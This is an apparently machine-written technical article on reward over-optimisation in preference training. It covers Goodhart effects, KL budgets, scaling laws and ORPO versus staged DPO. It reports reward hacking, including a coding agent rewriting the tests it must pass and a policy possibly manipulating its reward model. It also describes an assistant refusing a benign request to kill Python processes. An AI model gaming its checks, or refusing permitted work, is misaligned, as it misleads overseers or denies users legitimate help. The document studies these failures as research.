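# Reward over-optimisation and the design of one-stage preference training

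## What preference training optimises and how it goes too far

Preference training adjusts a language model so that it gives answers people prefer. Developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, turn many such choices into a numerical score, and change the model so that its answers score higher. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The score only approximates what people want, so if training raises it far enough, the answers keep scoring higher while getting worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

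### Policies, examples and preference pairs

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This produces a model that continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, after pretraining alone. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a federal gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

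Mathematically, a model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on prompts with good answers attached, minimising −log π(y | x), the negative log-probability of each answer. This teaches the model the format of a reply and the basics of following instructions, but not which of two decent answers is better. A preference pair supplies that information by labelling one of two answers to the same prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

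### From pairs to a reward

To turn comparisons into scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of preferring one answer to the other:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers to a prompt have equal rewards, the predicted probability that either is preferred is 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability that it is preferred rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Since only the gap matters, adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change any prediction. An answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another.

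The model also implies that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they should usually prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences break this rule. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons, and labellers disagree with each other in ways that pairwise data cannot disentangle. A single reward therefore simplifies people's preferences even before any model is trained on it.

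A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually start from a copy of the SFT model, add a final layer that outputs one number, and minimise −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)) over the collected pairs. The trained model's output is a proxy reward, which stands for the quality called the true reward.

### The standard objective

RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

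expected proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation averages over prompts and the policy's own answers. The second term measures drift from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions match. If a policy kept only a set of answers that held half of the reference model's probability, and left their relative odds unchanged, its KL divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

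The objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Several methods can raise the proxy reward. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. Policy-gradient training samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has been the most common policy-gradient method in RLHF.

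### How the policy comes to carry its own reward

Direct preference losses skip the separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which follows from the objective above in a few lines.

Fix a prompt x, and define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

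expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π = π_opt. This best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. At β = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.2 above another, its odds relative to that answer are multiplied by e², about 7.4.

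Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π_opt leaves a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference model and the pairs:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)) − β log(π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)) ).

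This loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model, with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward, which is why Rafailov and colleagues call that term an implicit reward. There is still a proxy reward, but it is part of the policy.

Each training step follows the gradient of the loss, raising the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The step is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model degenerated into repeating one word.

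The derivation shows only that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry model holds and training reaches the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at that optimum. The loss also depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

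*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology. Because these answers scored above average, policy-gradient training kept making them more likely until the run collapsed. This single case doesn't show how common such failures are, but Lambert lists over-apologising among the usual signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

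The reward model in such a run stays fixed while the policy changes, and Huang and colleagues argue that this is the root cause of over-optimisation. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, and its errors grow as training shifts the policy towards answers unlike those.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people use it to control the outcome. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied the idea to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where overoptimisation means optimising a learned proxy so hard that the true objective suffers. They observed it with best-of-n as well as with reinforcement learning, so the training algorithm can't be the only cause.

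Over-optimisation is the regime in which further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. It starts when the true reward peaks, so a policy just past the peak may still be much better than the initial model.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this concrete. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. A good one (true quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) each have probability 0.49, and a bad one (0.4) has probability 0.02. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the bad answer has in abundance. The proxies come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer narrowly wins. Applying the formula for π_opt at several values of β gives these averages:

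| β | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mainly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, and quality rises. Once the mediocre answer has almost no probability left, training can only increase the proxy reward further by moving probability from the good answer to the bad one.

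For policies of this form, as 1/β grows, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward among the policy's current answers. The average proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward among those answers. Variance is never negative, so the average proxy reward never falls. Over-optimisation begins where the covariance turns negative. In the example, the covariance is positive under the reference model, so checking the reward on that model's typical answers would not have revealed the problem.

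### What over-optimisation is not

A reward model overfits when it predicts its training pairs well but held-out pairs badly. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes this problem, which arises in fitting the reward model, from over-optimisation, which arises in training the policy, and shows how the first contributes to the second. The estimated reward converges to the true reward with unlimited data, but errors remain when data is limited, and training a policy to maximise that estimate under an ever looser KL constraint can leave it far from the best policy.

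A reward model can pass the held-out test and still lead to over-optimisation. If labellers had tended to choose apologetic answers, the pattern would appear in both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, so accuracy would look fine on both. Probably the most useful distinction for a designer is that validation accuracy measures agreement with labellers on answers already collected, while training produces new ones.

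Reward hacking is a broader term than over-optimisation. It includes a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items and never finishes, and a coding agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that, across the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair is hackable unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

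Taken literally, the theorem implies that practically every learned reward is hackable. But it concerns whether a harmful change of policy exists, and does not show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether hackable proxies are safe under limited optimisation.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of hacking that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on a base policy's answers, and optimisation must leave the true reward lower than the base policy's. By that standard, the example policy at β = 0.01 is over-optimised but not hacking, because its true reward of 0.784 is still above the base policy's 0.743, while at β = 0.005 it is both over-optimised and hacking.

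Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward misspecification as a proxy that fails to keep the true ordering of answers. This includes the three-answer example, where moderate training helped. It also includes proxies whose covariance with the true reward is already negative on the reference model's ordinary answers. With such a proxy, every training step does harm. Stopping earlier only reduces the damage, so fixing the problem requires different data or a different reward.

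The cases are not always easy to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) lists both unreliable scores on unfamiliar answers and spurious correlations in the learned reward as causes of reward exploitation, and a real reward model is likely to have some of each. Excessive refusals can also have several causes. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to kill all Python processes on a server. Lambert argues that much of the explanation lies in the balance between safety and helpfulness that developers wrote into their data guidelines, and in deployment settings such as the system prompt, although the refusal looks like the result of too much safety training. Lighter training on the same data would have fixed only part of the problem.

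### The optimisation landscape

The formula for π_opt gives the distribution that training would reach if it could produce any distribution. Real training can only change a network's parameters, a little at a time. The optimisation landscape is the loss as a function of those parameters. Each point is one possible model, and the height at that point is the model's loss. Gradient descent takes small steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Because a model has billions of parameters, picturing the landscape as hills and valleys is only a rough aid.

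A loss assigns a value to every setting of the model's parameters. Changing the reward model, the preference pairs or β changes those values, while changing the starting model only changes where training begins. The true reward also depends on the parameters, but nobody can compute it, so every training step follows the proxy reward.

Three difficulties follow for anyone designing a run:

- **Slopes too flat to follow.** If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy samples, no answer stands out from the average and the update has almost nothing to work with. Huang and colleagues report that this happens especially late in training, when the answers have grown alike.
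- **Slopes that lead to bad answers.** The apology run had a perfectly good slope to follow. It led to the wrong place, and a better optimiser would have arrived there sooner.
- **Goals whose slopes conflict.** A step that lowers the loss for helpfulness may raise the loss for safety. In terms of gradients, the two point in partly opposite directions, and the step that training actually takes depends on how the designer weights them.

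### One stage or several

In staged training, developers first use SFT to train the pretrained model by imitation, then train the result on preferences. The preference stage has its own data, learning rate and run length. In classical RLHF, developers fit a reward model between the two stages. The finished SFT model is usually both the starting point for preference training and the reference model.

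One-stage training starts from the pretrained model and minimises a combined loss in a single run:

L = L_SFT + λ · L_preference,

where λ sets the weight of preferences against imitation, and further terms, for safety as an example, can join the sum. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) is a published loss of this kind.

By the definitions above, DPO is staged training because it normally starts from an SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues call it single-stage, meaning that it merges reward modelling and policy training into one step.

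A one-stage run also has no finished SFT model to use as the reference for measuring drift, so its designer must either use the pretrained model or choose a preference loss that needs no reference, as ORPO does. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they first made one by training a model on the chosen answers, which reintroduces the extra training stage.

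## Estimating how far a proxy reward can be pushed

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and other researchers at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They optimised against that reward model to different degrees and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation the reward model's scores kept rising while people's ratings fell, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This showed that over-optimisation happens when real people are the judges, but measuring it this way requires new human ratings at every level of optimisation, which is too expensive to repeat for many reward models and dataset sizes.

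### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judges by using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as chosen, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The policy started as a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had been through SFT. They shifted the scores so that this starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

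Two simple formulas fitted the gold score. With d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises and β sets how quickly those gains shrink, with separate coefficients for each method. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit all sizes and β fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline in true reward.

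Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several shapes rather than deriving them, and the one for reinforcement learning must be wrong near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best evidence for the formulas is that the best-of-n one, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), predicted the new scores well when the team then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

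The curves are smooth only on average, so a handful of prompts is not enough to set a budget. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 had a far higher proxy reward, but it was a muddled description of a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge".

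Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. As *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, this rests on only two policy sizes, and under direct preference losses a 6.9B model over-optimised less than a 1B one. (Wang and colleagues describe the same decline at high KL divergence in DPO.)

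Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty from the standard objective. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, making the policy settle at a smaller divergence on the same curve of gold reward against divergence. If that holds generally, the penalty and the stopping point both control how far the policy moves, and a designer shouldn't expect a stronger penalty to find better answers at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be especially sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, which slows drift from the starting policy even with no explicit penalty.

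### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With the illustrative, not fitted, values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL of 4 nats, and the gain is 1. This corresponds to n of about 147 under the usual best-of-n formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At d = 4 the gain is back to zero, and the selected answers are no better than the reference model's. Reaching that point, at 16 nats, would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Even at n = 60,000, a policy with these coefficients would keep about two thirds of its peak gain. The computation required for best-of-n therefore incidentally limits over-optimisation. Gradient training has no such limit, because the parameters can keep moving for as long as the run lasts.

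For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gain is βd*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats. Lower β to 0.4 and it moves to d = 4.48, or 20 nats. A change of one fifth in β has nearly tripled the budget, because the ratio α/β sits inside an exponential. Anyone who extrapolates a peak from the early part of a training run should expect a wide margin of error.

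Fortunately the curves are fairly flat around the peak. Under the two formulas, the share of the peak gain that a policy keeps depends only on its KL divergence relative to the KL divergence at the peak, whatever the coefficients:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
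| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence does less harm than overshooting to double it, so a designer who is unsure where the peak is should aim low. Overshooting is also easy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that lasts twice as long as it should ends at about four times the ideal divergence.

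### Why the true reward falls

The most obvious explanation is noise, and noise turns out not to be enough. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent random error with mean zero, and both follow normal distributions. Among answers with proxy reward c, the average true reward is then

μ + (c − μ) · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)),

where μ is the average true reward over all answers. If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 above average on the proxy are on average only 1 better in truth. Part of the selection has gone into picking lucky errors. This is regressional Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law in which selection on a noisy measure delivers less than the measure promises. But the fraction in the formula is always positive, so more selection still gives better answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the declines they saw need a further cause,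 or errors of a different shape.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy produces answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any labeller saw. The paper reports that optimised policies had given very long answers where a short one would have been better. In the paper's interpretation, extremal Goodhart accounts for most of β, while regressional Goodhart lowers α below the slope that the proxy reward would suggest.

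The reward model's errors may also be heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a million gets a hugely inflated score for reasons unrelated to its quality. Strong enough selection will pick those answers, which will be no better than average. Errors of this kind can erase the whole gain, but the true reward falls below its starting point only if the reward model favours something that goes along with bad answers, such as the spurious feature in the three-answer example, and the policy can produce it.

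Such errors needn't be common to matter. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the top-scoring answers, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. They compared plain best-of-n with a softened version that picks among the n answers at random, with odds that favour high scores. When the two rewards disagreed only in the top 5% of answers, the softened version earned about 10% more true reward once n reached roughly 50. So few bad scores matter because the best of 50 answers comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

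None of these measurements include over-optimisation caused by deliberate manipulation of the reward model, which a sufficiently capable policy might attempt. The GPT-3 models of 2022 were too weak for this, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for policies that are capable of it.

### How much gain the preference data can support

A reward model's errors depend on how many comparisons it learned from. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same data reduced the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. More data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but the team found no simple rule linking α and β to the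 amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a rule. Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The designer collects M comparisons, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards. The reference policy picks relevant answers without regard to reward, so it averages μ. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, within a divergence budget of K nats. Its average gain over the reference policy can then be no larger than

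σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof deals with the two limits separately. For the divergence budget, it uses a standard inequality: for any function f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times an answer's reward above μ, for some positive t. Under the reference policy that reward is normal, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

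gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K). Put differently, shifting the average of a normal distribution up by z standard deviations costs z²/2 nats. A gain of 3σ costs at least 4.5 nats, however good the reward model is.

The data limit follows from the number of labelled answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so picking an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. At best, a policy picks the best of the relevant labelled answers, or an average answer if none of them is better than average. The expected maximum of N normal draws with standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean. With the average answer as a fallback, the expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This bound holds however the designer fits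 the reward model. It also holds for noisy labels, because noise can't add information about the rewards.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is close to attainable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers gives a full ranking of them. A policy that picks the top relevant answers from that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. They advise letting K grow like log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes information the designer has already collected and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

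The data ceiling rises slowly with more comparisons because of the logarithm. With p = 1 and 600 comparisons, log(1 + 1,200) is 7.1 and the data ceiling is 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 and the ceiling is 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by about 37%. At a budget of 4 nats, the limit is 2.8σ in both cases because K is the smaller of the two terms. The extra data could still make a real reward model more accurate at that distance, but only a larger budget would raise the limit.

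The bound levels off as K grows, whereas Gao's curves turn down. The proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable uses a proxy reward equal to the exact average of the true reward given the comparisons. Maximising such a proxy can't lower the true reward, because the two have the same expected value under every policy. Actual reward models make errors, and those errors cause the decline. The theory therefore bounds the useful budget but doesn't predict how much damage a larger one would do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a related model to argue that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a fixed, outcome-based objective will tend to cause catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about their preferences.

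### Testing the data ceiling

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled the answers for these comparisons from a 4B model, with 300 pairs for each of up to 1,000 prompts. They then scored 8,192 new answers to each of 128 other prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy.

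For the 0.6B proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the √(log M) result. Over this range √(log M) only grows from 2.5 to 3.6, and the two curves have nearly the same shape. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. When the team sampled noisy labels, about a third of the labels changed. The fits then explained between 95% and 96% of the variation for the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies, and log M fitted slightly better for the 0.6B proxy.

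These results are good evidence that the achievable gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the full formula. Each fit has a free slope and intercept, so it tests the shape of the curve, not the height of the ceiling. The largest n in the experiment corresponds to about 8 nats. If p were 1, that would be the tighter limit for any dataset of more than about 1,500 comparisons, but the peaks kept rising up to 300,000. Either p was far smaller than 1, or the proxies were still well below the ceiling. Adding comparisons also meant adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the value of more labels from that of more varied ones.

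The true rewards weren't quite normally distributed either. On the four prompts the team examined, the longer tail was on the low-reward side.

Two gaps matter more to a designer: all the preferences came from a reward model, and Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. Besides best-of-n, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy reward, which approximates the ideal policy π_opt from the standard objective. Neither method can produce an answer that the reference model didn't write, while a training run can. Gao and colleagues did train policies, but their labels were synthetic too. As they note, such an experiment leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. If raters prefer answers that only look correct, they add a second source of over-optimisation, which can't be detected with a gold model.

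### Setting a budget

Published coefficients don't transfer to a new model and dataset, so a designer has to measure the curve. Best-of-n is the easiest place to start because it needs no training. The designer samples many answers from the reference model on prompts that the reward model hasn't seen, then scores each answer twice, once with the proxy and once with a better judge, such as people or a larger model. The judge should have as little in common with the proxy as possible. If both learned from the same labels, they will share mistakes, and the measured peak will come later than the true one.

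One set of N scored answers per prompt is enough to estimate the expected true reward of best-of-n sampling for every n from 1 to N. If the answers are sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, the answer in position i has the highest proxy reward in a random subset of n answers with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sum of the judge's scores weighted by these probabilities gives the expected true reward at that n, without repeated sampling.

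Khalaf and colleagues turn this into a one-off calibration that finds the n at which the true reward stops rising. They tested it on 44-million-parameter proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the unmodified reference model did best. Their method relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, but that is too general, because the true reward can peak several times if quality rises and falls repeatedly among the top-scoring answers. The theorem holds if quality, plotted against the proxy's ranking, has a single peak. Plotting the true reward against n is an easy way to check for extra peaks.

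The calibration gives a value of n for best-of-n, or an early warning that a reward model is poor, but it doesn't give a KL limit for a training run. To set that limit, the designer needs a short pilot run with the intended algorithm and a judge score for each saved checkpoint. Fitting the reinforcement learning formula to those scores gives a first estimate of the peak, and the table above is a reason to set the limit below it. The data ceiling is only a rough check on the result, because nobody knows p. Changing p from 1 to 0.01 lowers log(pM) by 4.6 nats.

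The KL budget has to come from the same algorithm because methods differ greatly in how much KL divergence they use. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold reward and to pass it. A policy can move a long way through changes unrelated to reward, such as different phrasing, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold reward.

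Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, best-of-n can move it by at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 4 nats at n = 147. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is very unlikely, as with long replies, but it can be far too high for yes-or-no questions and stock refusals.

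A one-stage run makes the comparison harder still. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the starting policy had already finished SFT, so all the KL divergence came from optimising the reward. If a one-stage run measures drift from the pretrained model, the total also includes everything the policy learned by imitation, such as the habit of answering questions. A KL budget taken from a staged run could therefore be used up before the preference term had any effect. The designer can compare the run with an otherwise identical one with λ = 0, which trains on imitation alone, or plot the judge's score against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence.

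## Choosing between one combined stage and separate stages

A one-stage run makes drift harder to measure, so it needs other advantages to justify choosing it. The usual claims are that it uses less compute, needs no reference model, and avoids a second stage in which the model forgets what it learned in the first. Some of these claims hold up, but several of the published results compare a well-tuned one-stage run with a badly tuned or even broken staged one.

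### The case for a single stage

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) makes the best-known argument for a combined stage, which is that SFT does not directly make bad answers less likely. When they trained OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on only the chosen answers from a preference dataset, the rejected answers also became more likely, sometimes more so than the chosen ones. Both answers in a pair usually have the form of a chat reply, so a model that learns the form from one becomes more likely to write the other. Adding a preference term to the same run can keep the probability of the rejected answers down while the model is still learning the format.

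ORPO also needs less computation than DPO. For each preference pair, DPO runs both answers through the policy and the reference model, which takes four forward passes. ORPO runs them only through the policy, which takes two. Both methods also run a backward pass through the policy for each answer, and a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. In total, DPO uses the equivalent of about eight forward passes per pair and ORPO about six, so ORPO saves about a quarter. If the set of pairs is fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then unload the reference model. That removes most of ORPO's advantage in memory and computation.

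The remaining argument against separate stages is forgetting. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *HuatuoGPT-3*, a report on medical language models, that each new stage changes the objective and the data, which can erase abilities the model learned earlier. They add that each stage has its own settings to tune.

### How ORPO combines imitation and preference

In ORPO and similar losses, both terms of the combined loss L_SFT + λ · L_align use the same preference pair, and the SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. This adds almost no computation, because the alignment term already uses the chosen answer's probability.

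ORPO starts from a length-adjusted probability p, the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. Without the adjustment, the probability of any long answer would be practically zero. The odds of the answer are p / (1 − p), so p = 0.5 gives odds of 1 and p = 0.8 gives odds of 4. With p_c for the chosen answer and p_r for the rejected one, the loss is

L_ORPO = −log p_c − λ log σ(log odds_c − log odds_r).

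To find the gradient of the alignment term, start with a single answer. The derivative of log(p / (1 − p)) works out as

∇ log odds = ∇ log p / (1 − p).

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), and here 1 − σ(z) equals odds_r / (odds_c + odds_r). Calling that fraction δ gives

∇L_align = −δ · [ ∇ log p_c / (1 − p_c) − ∇ log p_r / (1 − p_r) ].

Like the weighting in DPO, the factor δ shrinks the step towards zero once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The factor 1 / (1 − p) increases the gradient for answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. Hong and colleagues mistakenly say at one point that it amplifies the gradient when the probability is low.

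Suppose p_c = 0.5 and p_r = 0.4. Then δ = 0.4, and the alignment term pushes the chosen answer up with weight 0.8λ and the rejected answer down with weight 0.67λ. The SFT term pushes the chosen answer up with weight 1. Hong and colleagues used λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At λ = 0.1, the total push on the chosen answer is about sixteen times the push on the rejected one, so in this example ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected answer.

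The penalty on rejected answers is deliberately mild. If the chosen answer's probability, p_c, is 0.5, training has to push the rejected answer's probability, p_r, down to about 0.17 for the ratio of probabilities to reach 3, but only to 0.25 for the ratio of odds to reach 3. Hong and colleagues argue that suppressing rejected answers too hard can make a model degenerate while it is still learning to answer questions, because those answers contain plenty of ordinary useful language.

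### What ORPO beat in 2024

Hong and colleagues reported scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, reached a win rate of 6.35% after ORPO and 0.78% after SFT followed by DPO. Llama 2 7B reached 9.44% with ORPO, while the team's own run of SFT and DPO on the same model produced output they could not evaluate.

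Those staged baselines clearly failed, so they provide little evidence about staged training done properly. Zephyr β, a chat model that another team built from Mistral 7B by SFT and DPO, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 10.99%. ORPO brought the same pretrained model to 11.33%, or 12.20% with a cleaned version of the preference data. All three scores have a standard error of about one point. ORPO therefore roughly matched a competent staged run while using fewer datasets, which was a respectable result in 2024 but not evidence that staging does harm.

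Results on smaller OPT models were also mixed. On prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, a reward model scored ORPO's answers above DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters and 71% of the time at 1.3 billion. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the figures were 49% and 58%.

### A controlled comparison

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, made a much cleaner comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 61,000 preference pairs of UltraFeedback and used the chosen answers from the same pairs for SFT, so the separate stage added no new information. The one-stage runs made one or two passes over the data, while the staged runs made one pass of SFT and one of preference training. The team tuned the learning rate for every method, and λ as well for the one-stage runs.

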